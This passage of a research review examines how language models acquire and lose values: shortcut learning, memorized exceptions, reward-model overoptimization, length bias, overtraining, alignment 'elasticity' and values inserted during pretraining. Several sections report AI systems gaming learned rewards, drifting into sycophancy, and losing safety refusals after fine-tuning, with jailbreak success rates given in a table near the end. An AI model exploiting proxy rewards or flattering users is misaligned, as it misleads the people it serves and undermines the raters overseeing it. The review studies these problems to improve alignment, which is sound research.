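More recent work has looked for the memorized exceptions inside networks. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues switched off one to three channels (groups of parameters that detect a pattern) in a network trained on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the training images fell by up to 12 percentage points for rare groups and by at most about 2 for common groups. Accuracy on new rare examples stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if the channels had stored particular training images. They call this spurious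 memorization. However, even before any channels were switched off, the network classified only 48% and 70% of the two rare groups' training images correctly, so it was far from memorizing them all. It is also unclear where in a network memorization occurs. *FairDropout* (2025) contrasts early findings that it occurs mainly in the later layers with newer evidence that it can occur at any depth.

If language models store exceptions to a value in the same way, a small change in later training could erase the exceptions and leave the shortcut intact, though nobody appears to have tested this.

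### One hundred comparisons about honesty

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the more honest one. In 95 pairs, the more honest answer is also the more pleasing one. In the other 5, it is unwelcome, such as when it tells someone their business plan will fail. The model can always tell which answer is more pleasing, but it misjudges which is more honest in 10% of each group. The table shows how many errors the model makes if it memorizes nothing and always picks the answer it judges more honest, or always picks the more pleasing one.

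| Training data | "Please the reader" | "Be honest" |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 pairs, counted equally | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| All 100 pairs, with the 5 exceptions counted 19 times each | 95 of 190 | 19 of 190 |
| 5 exceptions and 5 of the other pairs | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

When all pairs count equally, pleasing the reader leaves fewer errors than honesty does, so a model of any size is likely to learn to please the reader. Reweighting the pairs makes a model that can't memorize likely to learn honesty instead. A model with spare capacity can still learn to please the reader and memorize the 5 exceptions. This takes less storage than learning honesty and memorizing the 10 pairs whose honesty it misjudges. With the balanced data, honesty leaves fewer errors to memorize, so a model of either size learns it.

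Developers could easily miss the problem, because on new pairs from the same source, the model that learned to please would agree with the raters 95% of the time and the one that learned honesty only 90%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves the related result that, in a simple class of models, relying on a shortcut can improve performance on data like the training data.

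Honesty also wins on the full data if there are more than 10 exceptions among the 100 pairs, or if the model misjudges honesty in fewer than 5% of them. A larger model could meet the second condition more easily, because extra parameters may help it recognize honesty. But they also give it more room to store exceptions, which has the opposite effect.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that the second effect can outweigh the first. They used ordinary training without reweighting, and compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch. Larger pretrained networks did better than smaller ones on the rare groups of Waterbirds and of MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network had about 18% lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one. Among networks trained from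 scratch, size made no clear difference.

More pretraining data can have a similar effect. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on sentences that fitted two rules at once. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contains "the". The researchers then tested the models on sentences where the rules disagreed. When the training sentences never separated the rules, only a model pretrained on about 30 billion words often followed the grammatical one. The others needed some exceptions:

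| Words of pretraining data | Share of exceptions at which the grammatical rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often none needed |

Most of the models with little pretraining could already recognize the grammatical features when no superficial rule competed with them. Further pretraining mainly made the models more likely to use those features. This may matter for values too, since a model that can tell honest answers from dishonest ones won't necessarily learn honesty from examples that also fit a simpler rule.

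The 5 exceptions in 100 would have been plenty for most of these models, but honesty is much harder to recognize than a verb ending. Warstadt and colleagues expect such higher-level features to need more data. They also allowed smaller models for the smaller datasets, so their results do not fully separate the effect of pretraining data from that of model size.

### What happens when a model optimizes a learned preference

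Developers use reward models to train other models, and this training favors whatever answers score highest, including answers unlike any the raters compared. A reward model that agrees with raters on 95% of pairs may therefore not be good enough.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that simulated robots can fail badly even when their reward models predict preferences accurately. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of robot behaviour. The reward model for a robot that feeds a patient predicted new comparisons with 97.6% accuracy. But in the training examples the spoon nearly always approached from the front, and the model had learned to score how far back the spoon was rather than how close it was to the mouth. A robot trained on this reward tried to move the spoon behind the patient's head.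 In an itch-scratching task, the reward model was 92.8% accurate, but the robot trained on it succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% for a robot trained on the true reward.

Measuring this effect in language models would normally take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, even while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization.

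They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the language model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With d = √KL, the gold score R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's flaws lower it later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β with a score of α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the peak score and the distance at which the decline begins. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

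Larger proxies gave better results. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. The larger proxies therefore did better mainly because they held up better under heavy optimization, which is close to what value robustness requires.

More data also improved proxies of every size, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, and larger proxies generally improved faster. With fewer comparisons, all of them did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave no better gold score than one, but a single pass over four times as much data gave a much better score.

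Spare capacity is unlikely to explain why larger proxies did better. Each comparison has one of two outcomes, so 90,000 labels contain at most 90,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, even the smallest proxy, with 3 million parameters, could store about 120 times that much. The larger proxies probably did better because they represented the answers better.

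The group suspected that two reward models with the same error on new comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever combination of parameters and comparisons produced that error. Their results weakly supported this. If they are right, the ratio of parameters to preference data matters only because it affects how well the reward model predicts preferences. But the study didn't vary the amount of text used to pretrain the proxy reward models, so the ratio of parameters to pretraining data could still have a separate effect.

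The gold model is also an easier target than human raters. Its labels are correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out cases in which raters choose an answer that only looks honest. In those cases, a proxy that copied the raters perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

### Answer length as a shortcut

Raters tend to choose longer answers, partly because these often contain more information. A reward model can therefore learn to score length itself. This makes length a real example of a shortcut, and a convenient one because length is easy to measure, unlike honesty.

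Length influences the learned preferences of smaller models more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The trained model still has an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely training has made it to give a particular answer. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and calculated how much of the variation in this implicit reward came from length. The share was clearly highest for the smallest model, which also started to overoptimize almost immediately. All Pythia models were pretrained on the same text, so the smallest one also had the most tokens per parameter.

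Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models with "limited capacity" rely more on simple features. By this they mean either a weaker model or a tighter limit on how far training may move it, not a shortage of storage. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that spare storage helps a classifier keep a shortcut. Penalizing length in training did not stop the overoptimization, so length is not the only problem.

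In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) varied both parameters and comparisons over a wider range, training reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They used votes to determine which answer people preferred. At first the models' choices depended more on answer length than the voters' choices did, but this difference shrank with more comparisons and with more parameters.

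The models learned in a similar order to the one in the example of the 100 comparisons. Very early in training, accuracy was already 82% on pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Each model saw every pair only once, so memorizing an exception could not prevent errors on later exceptions. This is much like Bayat and colleagues' experiment without noise features, where repeated mistakes pushed the model away from its shortcut.

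More preference data per parameter did not always make the smaller reward models better at identifying correct answers. Wang and colleagues measured this ability with six tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six as it was trained on more comparisons. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to generalize on any of them, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones.

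However, none of the models improved with more data on tests based on the preferences of ordinary users or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because these users and GPT-4 favour longer answers, so a reward model that relies less on length agrees with them less. Whether relying less on length makes the model more faithful depends on whether the goal is to match what people choose or what they would choose if style did not sway them.

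A reward model shouldn't ignore length completely, because some longer answers are more informative, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out. The paper also describes evidence that length is closely tied to sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. In one reward model, the two occupied nearly the same region of the internal representations, and a language model optimized to exploit one also did more of the other. Evidence about length may therefore apply to sycophancy too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that length and reward still correlate at about 0.27 to 0.47 in recent reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias.

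### How much optimization the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, which is the largest KL divergence that training may reach, the best achievable improvement in the true reward grows roughly as

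√min(log M, K)

The formula comes from a simplified model in which each possible answer has a true reward drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n random draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log n). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only a fraction p of these are relevant to any one prompt. The comparisons therefore can't support a larger improvement than picking the best of about 2pM answers. The divergence budget imposes a separate limit of σ√(2K), and the smaller of the two applies:

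improvement ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained each proxy with a single pass over 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that optimization reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. When a third of the labels were wrong, log M fit that proxy slightly better than √log M. The data therefore clearly show diminishing returns, but they don't determine the exact curve.

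Returns diminish quickly under this formula. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41%. The formula also implies that developers should let a model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. Moving it further than that risks optimizing the proxy's errors.

The formula doesn't include the number of parameters. The upper limit applies to any reward model, because in the simplified setting the comparisons provide no information about answers that weren't compared. A real reward model can generalize from one answer to another, and a larger one can probably do so better. Extra parameters may therefore matter in ways the theory leaves out, although the same type of curve fitted all three proxy sizes well.

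### Why more parameters hurt in one case and help in the other

The studies that varied the number of parameters differ in what the extra parameters brought with them and in how long training continued.

| Study | Extra parameters pretrained? | Training | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | No | Until large models fitted every example, with reweighting | More reliance on the shortcut |
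| Pham and colleagues | In some runs | Until models fitted nearly every example | Less reliance if pretrained, otherwise little change |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | One pass | Better true score under optimization |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Yes | One pass | Less reliance on length |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | One pass | Less reliance on length |

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, larger models mainly had more capacity to fit individual images. In the reward-model studies, larger models had also learned more in pretraining, which could help them recognize what the raters were responding to. The reward models usually saw each comparison only once, so they had little opportunity to compensate for a bad rule by memorizing its exceptions.

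More parameters are therefore likely to make a learned preference more faithful if they come with better understanding and the data contain enough varied exceptions. They can make it less faithful if exceptions are rare, the model recognizes the shortcut more easily than the intended value, and training repeats the same examples until the model fits them all. Fine-tuning on a small set of value examples could meet all three conditions. But by the earlier capacity estimates, nearly any current model could memorize such a set, so choosing a smaller model would not usually prevent the problem.

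This evidence gives little reason to think the pretraining ratio itself determines how faithful a preference is. More parameters and more pretraining data change the ratio in opposite directions, yet both made models less reliant on shortcuts, so greater ability explains the results better than the ratio does. A direct test would train pretrained models with equal loss but very different ratios on the same comparisons, varying the share of exceptions to the shortcut and the number of passes through the data. If spare capacity itself matters, the models with more parameters should rely more on the shortcut when exceptions are rare and there are many passes.

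## Does overtraining make values harder to instil or easier to lose?

A model that has learned the right rule must also keep it through later training. Overtraining makes a model better at predicting text, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that past some point it can make the fine-tuned model worse, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining.

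### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuned models

OLMo-1B is an open model with about a billion parameters, and its developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Springer's group fine-tuned these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. For each checkpoint they chose the learning rate that gave the best instruction-following.

Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better on every test. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one at 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as the one at 1.5 trillion, so the second half of pretraining brought no gain that survived fine-tuning.

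| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1.5 trillion | 1,500 | About level with the 3-trillion checkpoint |
| OLMo-1B | 2.3 trillion | 2,300 | Best of the three |
| OLMo-1B | 3 trillion | 3,000 | 2–3% below the 2.3-trillion checkpoint |
| OLMo-2-7B | Up to 3 trillion | Up to 430 | No decline |
| 30-million-parameter models | 4 billion to 128 billion | 130 to 4,300 | Decline on some tasks after long pretraining |

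The decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. If the ratio is what matters, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach the same point after about 17.5 trillion tokens, far more than the OLMo-2-7B checkpoints the group tested were trained on. K2-Horizon 7B, trained on 22 trillion tokens, would already be past it. But these results can't rule out the possibility that larger models are simply less prone to this decline at any ratio.

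The OLMo-1B checkpoints also differ in learning rate, because they all come from one training run. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run.

They first added random noise to the parameters of these models. The same amount of noise increased prediction error more in models with longer pretraining, which they call progressive sensitivity. The error after adding noise therefore falls early in pretraining, when the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, and rises later, when sensitivity grows faster. With more noise, the rise begins after fewer tokens. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

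Developers can partly compensate by fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, which changes the parameters less. The group tested this by choosing the best learning rate for each model on six fine-tuning tasks. Very long pretraining still made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting ordinary web text for four of the tasks, and worse at the fine-tuning task itself for two. So the models lost old abilities more often than they failed to learn new ones. When the group trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, later checkpoints kept getting better at the new task but lost more of what they could do before.

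### Why the damage may be unavoidable

Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model, a network that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. Its pretraining task consists of d independent features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. The network learns the features in order of strength, starting with the strongest, so it learns more of the weak ones when pretraining is longer.

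Suppose that every parameter then receives random noise with standard deviation γ. Learning feature n lowers the error by σₙ², but it also gives the noise one more feature to disturb, which adds 2dγ²σₙ. The net change in error is therefore about

(2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ

Learning a feature helps if its strength is above 2dγ² and hurts if it is below, where d is the number of features and γ is the noise level. With 100 features and noise of 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. Doubling the noise raises the threshold to 2, so pretraining stops being useful much earlier.

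Fine-tuning changes the features more systematically. If the new task requires feature n at a different strength, σₙ′, fine-tuning moves it there and adds (σₙ′ − σₙ)² to the pretraining error. This added error exceeds the original gain of σₙ² when σₙ′ is more than twice σₙ. Springer's group proved that if the two tasks differ enough in this way on all the weaker features, further pretraining makes the fine-tuned network steadily worse at its original task. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained network delays the damage, but the network then learns the new task less well.

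The theory gives less reason to stop pretraining early than this might suggest. In this simple network, a feature not learned at all in pretraining stays at zero throughout fine-tuning. The network with less pretraining avoids damage to the feature only because it doesn't have it, and it can't learn the part of the new task that depends on it. For example, if the feature is the ability to tell a tactful answer from an evasive one, developers can't use it to teach honesty to a model that lacks it. Real networks can form some new features during fine-tuning, so the trade-off is probably less strict for them.

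### Is the learning rate to blame?

Later work has focused on how sharply a model's error rises when its parameters change. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the increase in pretraining error caused by fine-tuning as

forgetting ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where ‖Δ‖ is how far fine-tuning moves the parameters and κ is the curvature of the error in that direction. A model with high curvature is called sharp, and one with low curvature flat. The approximation holds only for small changes, but it shows that a model can forget more either because fine-tuning moves it further or because it was sharper to begin with.

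*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that models become sharp mainly because developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. In simple settings, training with learning rate η becomes unstable once the loss curvature exceeds about 2/η, so lowering η lets the model settle in sharper regions.

Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, two models whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase, even though tokens per parameter kept rising, and then increased steeply once the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same time. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

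They also consider whether small models forget because they lack the capacity to fit the fine-tuning data and keep their old knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at various learning rates and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Lower learning rates preserved more of the old abilities, although each model's capacity was the same.

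If lowering the learning rate is the problem, keeping it constant should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Models trained with a constant learning rate were worse at predicting text but scored higher after fine-tuning. They beat the best alternative by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters, 1.1 points at 8 billion, and 0.7 points at 1 billion with about 2,000 tokens per parameter. These scores average several tests, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Truthfulness is closer to a value than what most tests in this literature measure, but a model can also fail TruthfulQA through ignorance.

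The learning rate can't be the only cause, because every model in Springer's controlled experiments finished with a learning rate of zero, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. Watts and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Springer's, also found that models trained in the standard way became more sensitive with more tokens. The two causes probably interact, with long pretraining doing the most harm when the learning rate also falls. The K2-Horizon checkpoints, which have a constant learning rate, could help separate the two.

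Developers can also reduce sharpness directly. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters where the loss stays low even if they shift slightly. They pretrained models with 60 million parameters on 3,200 tokens per parameter and fine-tuned them on code. For the same performance on code, fine-tuning raised the models' loss on web text by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and about 0.1 after sharpness-aware pretraining.

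The method also worked when they used it only at the end of training. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B trained on 4 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,700 per parameter, and trained it on 50 billion more. Compared with ordinary training on those 50 billion tokens, the sharpness-aware method led to 31% less forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics and 40% less damage from storing each parameter in only 4 bits. Two models with the same ratio of parameters to data can therefore differ a lot in how easily they forget.

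Weight decay also affects plasticity, which is how well a pretrained model learns new tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 20 or 140 tokens per parameter and varied the weight decay. In both cases, more weight decay than the usual 0.1 improved performance after fine-tuning. At 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the best text prediction, but 0.3 gave the best fine-tuned model. However, the models that learned new tasks best sometimes kept less of what they already knew.

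Han's group also tested safety. They fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then used another model to score how harmful the answers to 100 harmful prompts were. They report that more weight decay in pretraining helped here too. But they compared weight decay settings, not ratios of parameters to data, so we can't tell from this result whether overtraining makes safety harder to teach.

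### From lost abilities to lost values

Nearly all of these experiments measured prediction error or task performance. At least two things would have to be true for the results to carry over to values.

First, the sensitivity would have to persist through post-training. Springer and colleagues disturbed models that had only been pretrained, but developers instil most values in post-training, and the question is whether those values survive later training. Post-training might itself make the model less or more sensitive.

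Second, behaviour that depends on values would have to get worse as prediction error rises, which isn't guaranteed. A model could become worse at trivia while still refusing to help with forgery, or stop refusing while its trivia scores hold up. Some evidence suggests that safety doesn't degrade gradually. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, describe earlier findings that an aligned model stays safe as its parameters move in a random direction within a region they call a safety basin, but that safety suddenly collapses at the region's boundary. A model could therefore become much more sensitive while its refusals look unchanged, then stop refusing after one more round of fine-tuning.

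Researchers could test the link directly by giving models with different pretraining ratios the same post-training and comparing the widths of their safety basins, measured by how much random noise each model can tolerate before it becomes unsafe. No one appears to have run this version of Springer's noise experiment, with safety in place of prediction error.

Greater sensitivity could also make values easier to instil, because a smaller change to the parameters would be enough. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new features and to forget old ones. If so, such a model would be easy to align, but it would also easily lose those values when someone later fine-tuned it for another purpose.

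### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a different reason why alignment might not last. They argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour because it has seen so much more pretraining data than alignment data. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, an aligned model's tendency to return to that behaviour quickly under further training.

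Like Morris and colleagues, they treat a language model as a compression program. A dataset's compression rate, γ, is its compressed length divided by its original length, so a lower rate means the model predicts the text better. To make the mathematics manageable, they represent all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token. A model captures the exact probabilities down to a certain depth, which is greater for larger models. They compare datasets using the normalized rate log M − γ, where M is the number of branches at that depth.

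The theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a much smaller one D₂ (alignment), and an even smaller disturbance D₃ (later fine-tuning). With k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, it states that

d(normalized rate of D₂)/dl = Θ(k · d(normalized rate of D₁)/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the disturbance grows, the rate for the alignment data changes about k times as fast as the rate for the pretraining data. For 15 trillion pretraining tokens and 150 million alignment tokens, k is 100,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the weaker spring stretches further, and the alignment data act as the weaker spring.

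### How much does the theorem show?

The theorem relies on the strong assumption that the probabilities in all three datasets are independent and follow the same Pareto distribution, a type of heavy-tailed distribution. Ji and colleagues name this as the main theoretical limitation.

A bigger problem may be that the theorem assumes the model fits one mixture of all three datasets, whereas real models are trained on them one after another. Alignment data that made up one part in 100,000 of a single mixture would barely affect the model, but fine-tuning on the same amount of data can change a model's answers completely because it comes last.

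Ji and colleagues also interpret an increase in log M − γ as worse compression, but by the printed definition a higher value means better compression. This puts the direction of the effect in doubt, so the theorem supports a claim about the relative size of the two changes more strongly than it supports the claim that further training damages alignment.

The theorem implies that longer pretraining makes alignment more fragile relative to pretraining, but not that alignment is lost faster in absolute terms. In the proof, the change for the alignment data is proportional to 1/k and the change for the pretraining data to 1/k². With ten times as much pretraining data, the same disturbance would affect the alignment data a tenth as much and the pretraining data a hundredth as much.

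Finally, the result doesn't depend on the number of parameters. That number determines how many levels of the tree the model can capture, but this depth doesn't affect the final rates of change. The ratio in the theorem is pretraining tokens per alignment token, which developers can change by collecting more alignment data. Any evidence that tokens per parameter has an effect must therefore come from the experiments.

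### The experiments on resistance and rebound

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters and saved three checkpoints. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers generated by later ones, and later checkpoints on answers generated by earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered general instructions, truthfulness and safety. The size of the difference varied widely, with losses of 0.159 against 0.202 in one comparison and 0.1719 against 0.1721 in another.

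This is weak evidence that models tend to revert towards their pretrained state. A later checkpoint has already passed through the earlier state, so returning to it may be easier for that reason alone. The two directions also use different answers as training data, and the answers of earlier checkpoints may be easier to predict.

In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour started out better, but they declined faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. The researchers interpret this as the model approaching its pretraining behaviour and then resisting further change.

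Rebound increased with both parameters and pretraining data:

- **Parameters.** Among Qwen models with 0.5 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. A 72-billion-parameter model also showed elasticity.
- **Pretraining data.** Checkpoints of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, showed the same change as pretraining grew from 0.1 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, or from about 90 to 2,700 per parameter.

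Adding parameters lowers the ratio of tokens to parameters and adding tokens raises it, so elasticity doesn't depend on the ratio in any simple way. A small model trained on a lot of data and a large model trained on less could rebound equally fast. Ji and colleagues don't establish how elasticity relates to scaling laws, including how it grows with the number of parameters and how much data it takes to appear. The TinyLlama checkpoints also come from a single training run, so the learning rate could have affected them, as it may have affected the OLMo-1B results.

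Another possible explanation is that larger models and models with more pretraining learn more from each example. The negative examples taught the opposite of the desired behaviour, so a faster learner would decline faster even without any pull towards pretraining. When the group reversed the order, training on negative examples first, larger models again changed more, which fits both explanations. But faster learning doesn't explain why models with more positive training ended up worse.

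A cleaner test would use later training data that has nothing to do with the value. Bach and colleagues came close to this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen either at random or by how strongly each example would change the model's parameters. They then measured how often attacks could get the models to give harmful answers:

| Training examples | Qwen: successful attacks | Llama: successful attacks |
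|---|---|---|
| None (original aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Moderate effect on the parameters | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Strongest effect on the parameters | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Models trained on the examples with the strongest effect were also closest to the pretrained model in their distribution of answers, as elasticity predicts. But they were only slightly closer than models trained on random examples. For Qwen, the divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 instead of 0.15. Many of the strongest examples had very short answers, unlike the long ones an aligned assistant usually gives, so the resemblance to a pretrained model may be partly a matter of style. The study provides evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety, but it didn't vary pretraining, so it doesn't provide evidence that overtraining makes this worse.

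### What to expect from a small, heavily overtrained model

The two lines of research agree on how a model with 1 billion parameters and 3 trillion pretraining tokens compares with the same model earlier in pretraining, but they disagree on how it compares with a larger model.

| Compared with | Tokens per parameter in the other model | If progressive sensitivity carries over to values | If rebound follows the trends Ji and colleagues found |
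|---|---|---|---|
| The same model after 0.3 trillion tokens | 300 | The overtrained model loses its values more easily | The overtrained model loses its values faster |
| A 7-billion-parameter model after 3 trillion tokens | 430 | The overtrained model probably loses its values more easily | The overtrained model loses its values more slowly |

Both therefore suggest that values from post-training become less robust as a model of fixed size sees more pretraining data. This is probably the best-supported prediction here, though sharpness-aware training or a constant learning rate might weaken the effect. Only progressive sensitivity is consistent with an effect of the ratio itself. The main evidence for the second row is that OLMo-2-7B showed no decline by 3 trillion tokens.

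They also differ on what happens to a model that loses its values. If elasticity is right, the model reverts to behaving like a competent pretrained model. If sensitivity is the main problem, further training also damages its pretrained abilities, as happened in Springer's experiments. Both could happen in the same model, since tone and willingness to refuse may be easier to restore than factual knowledge.

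The disagreement matters most for values that a model learns from its pretraining data. Elasticity suggests that more pretraining data should make these values harder to change, while progressive sensitivity suggests that it could make them easier for later training to damage.

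## Do values placed in pretraining take firmer hold as the token budget grows?

Developers can put values into pretraining by adding text that expresses them. Only one study appears to have tried the same kind of text at two token budgets. In it, Minder and colleagues compared starting their method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, at the first token with starting it near the end of pretraining. The early start helped much more in the larger training run than in the smaller one.

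### Comments in a tenth of the documents

The method begins with a constitution, a list of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. A classifier flags every potentially harmful document in the corpus, and the team adds harmless documents of equal total length. Together these make up about 10% of all documents. A language model with the constitution in its prompt then reads each of these documents up to a random point and inserts a short first-person comment. In a sales pitch for a fraudulent investment, for example, the comment might object to deceiving the buyers and cite the article on honesty.

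A special marker precedes each comment and later introduces the assistant's answers in conversation. The model being trained learns to predict both the document and the comment, so it learns what people write and how one particular character responds. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text.

At each size, the team compared five models. One was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, one on the same comments only in mid-training, and one on them at both stages. The other two were never trained on the comments; one had ordinary pretraining, and the other learned nothing from the documents flagged as harmful. All five then went through identical fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with answers written by the same language model under the same constitution.

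The first test has 678 questions, each with four actions, only one of which complies with the constitution. The model doesn't see the constitution during the test. The second test uses moral dilemmas that the training never targeted. In one, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug relied on fabricated results, and it can either report the fabrication or hide it so that patients keep the drug. Hiding it counts as a risky choice. Many of the original risk labels were wrong, so the team rechecked them and used only the dilemmas whose labels were correct.

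Among the larger models, the one trained with comments from the start answered 66.7% of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 55.2% after ordinary pretraining, and it made risky choices 18.2 percentage points less often. Its choices implied a ranking of 16 values with truthfulness and justice at the top, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the models without comments from the start. Adding the comments only in mid-training barely changed the choices or the ranking.

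For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model, however, mid-training alone worked at least as well as an early start at both sizes. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, used a related method that also made a small model harder to attack. They inserted brief safety verdicts between passages of pretraining text. On real web text they tested only one size, 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Their other experiments used much smaller models and an artificial set of medical facts.

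### What grew between the two runs

On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early over starting in mid-training rose from about 4 points in the smaller run to 19 in the larger one. On the hardest third of the constitution questions it rose from about 7 points to 14, while on the full set it hardly changed. Minder and colleagues attribute the increase to the pretraining budget, but several things grew together:

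| | Smaller run | Larger run | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.7 billion | 3 billion | 1.8 times |
| Pretraining tokens | 100 billion | 500 billion | 5 times |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 167 | 2.8 times |
| Training computation (6ND) | 1.0 × 10^21 | 9.0 × 10^21 | 8.8 times |
| Documents with comments | About 10 million | 51.4 million | 5 times |
| Pretraining tokens per fine-tuning token | About 690 | About 3,450 | 5 times |

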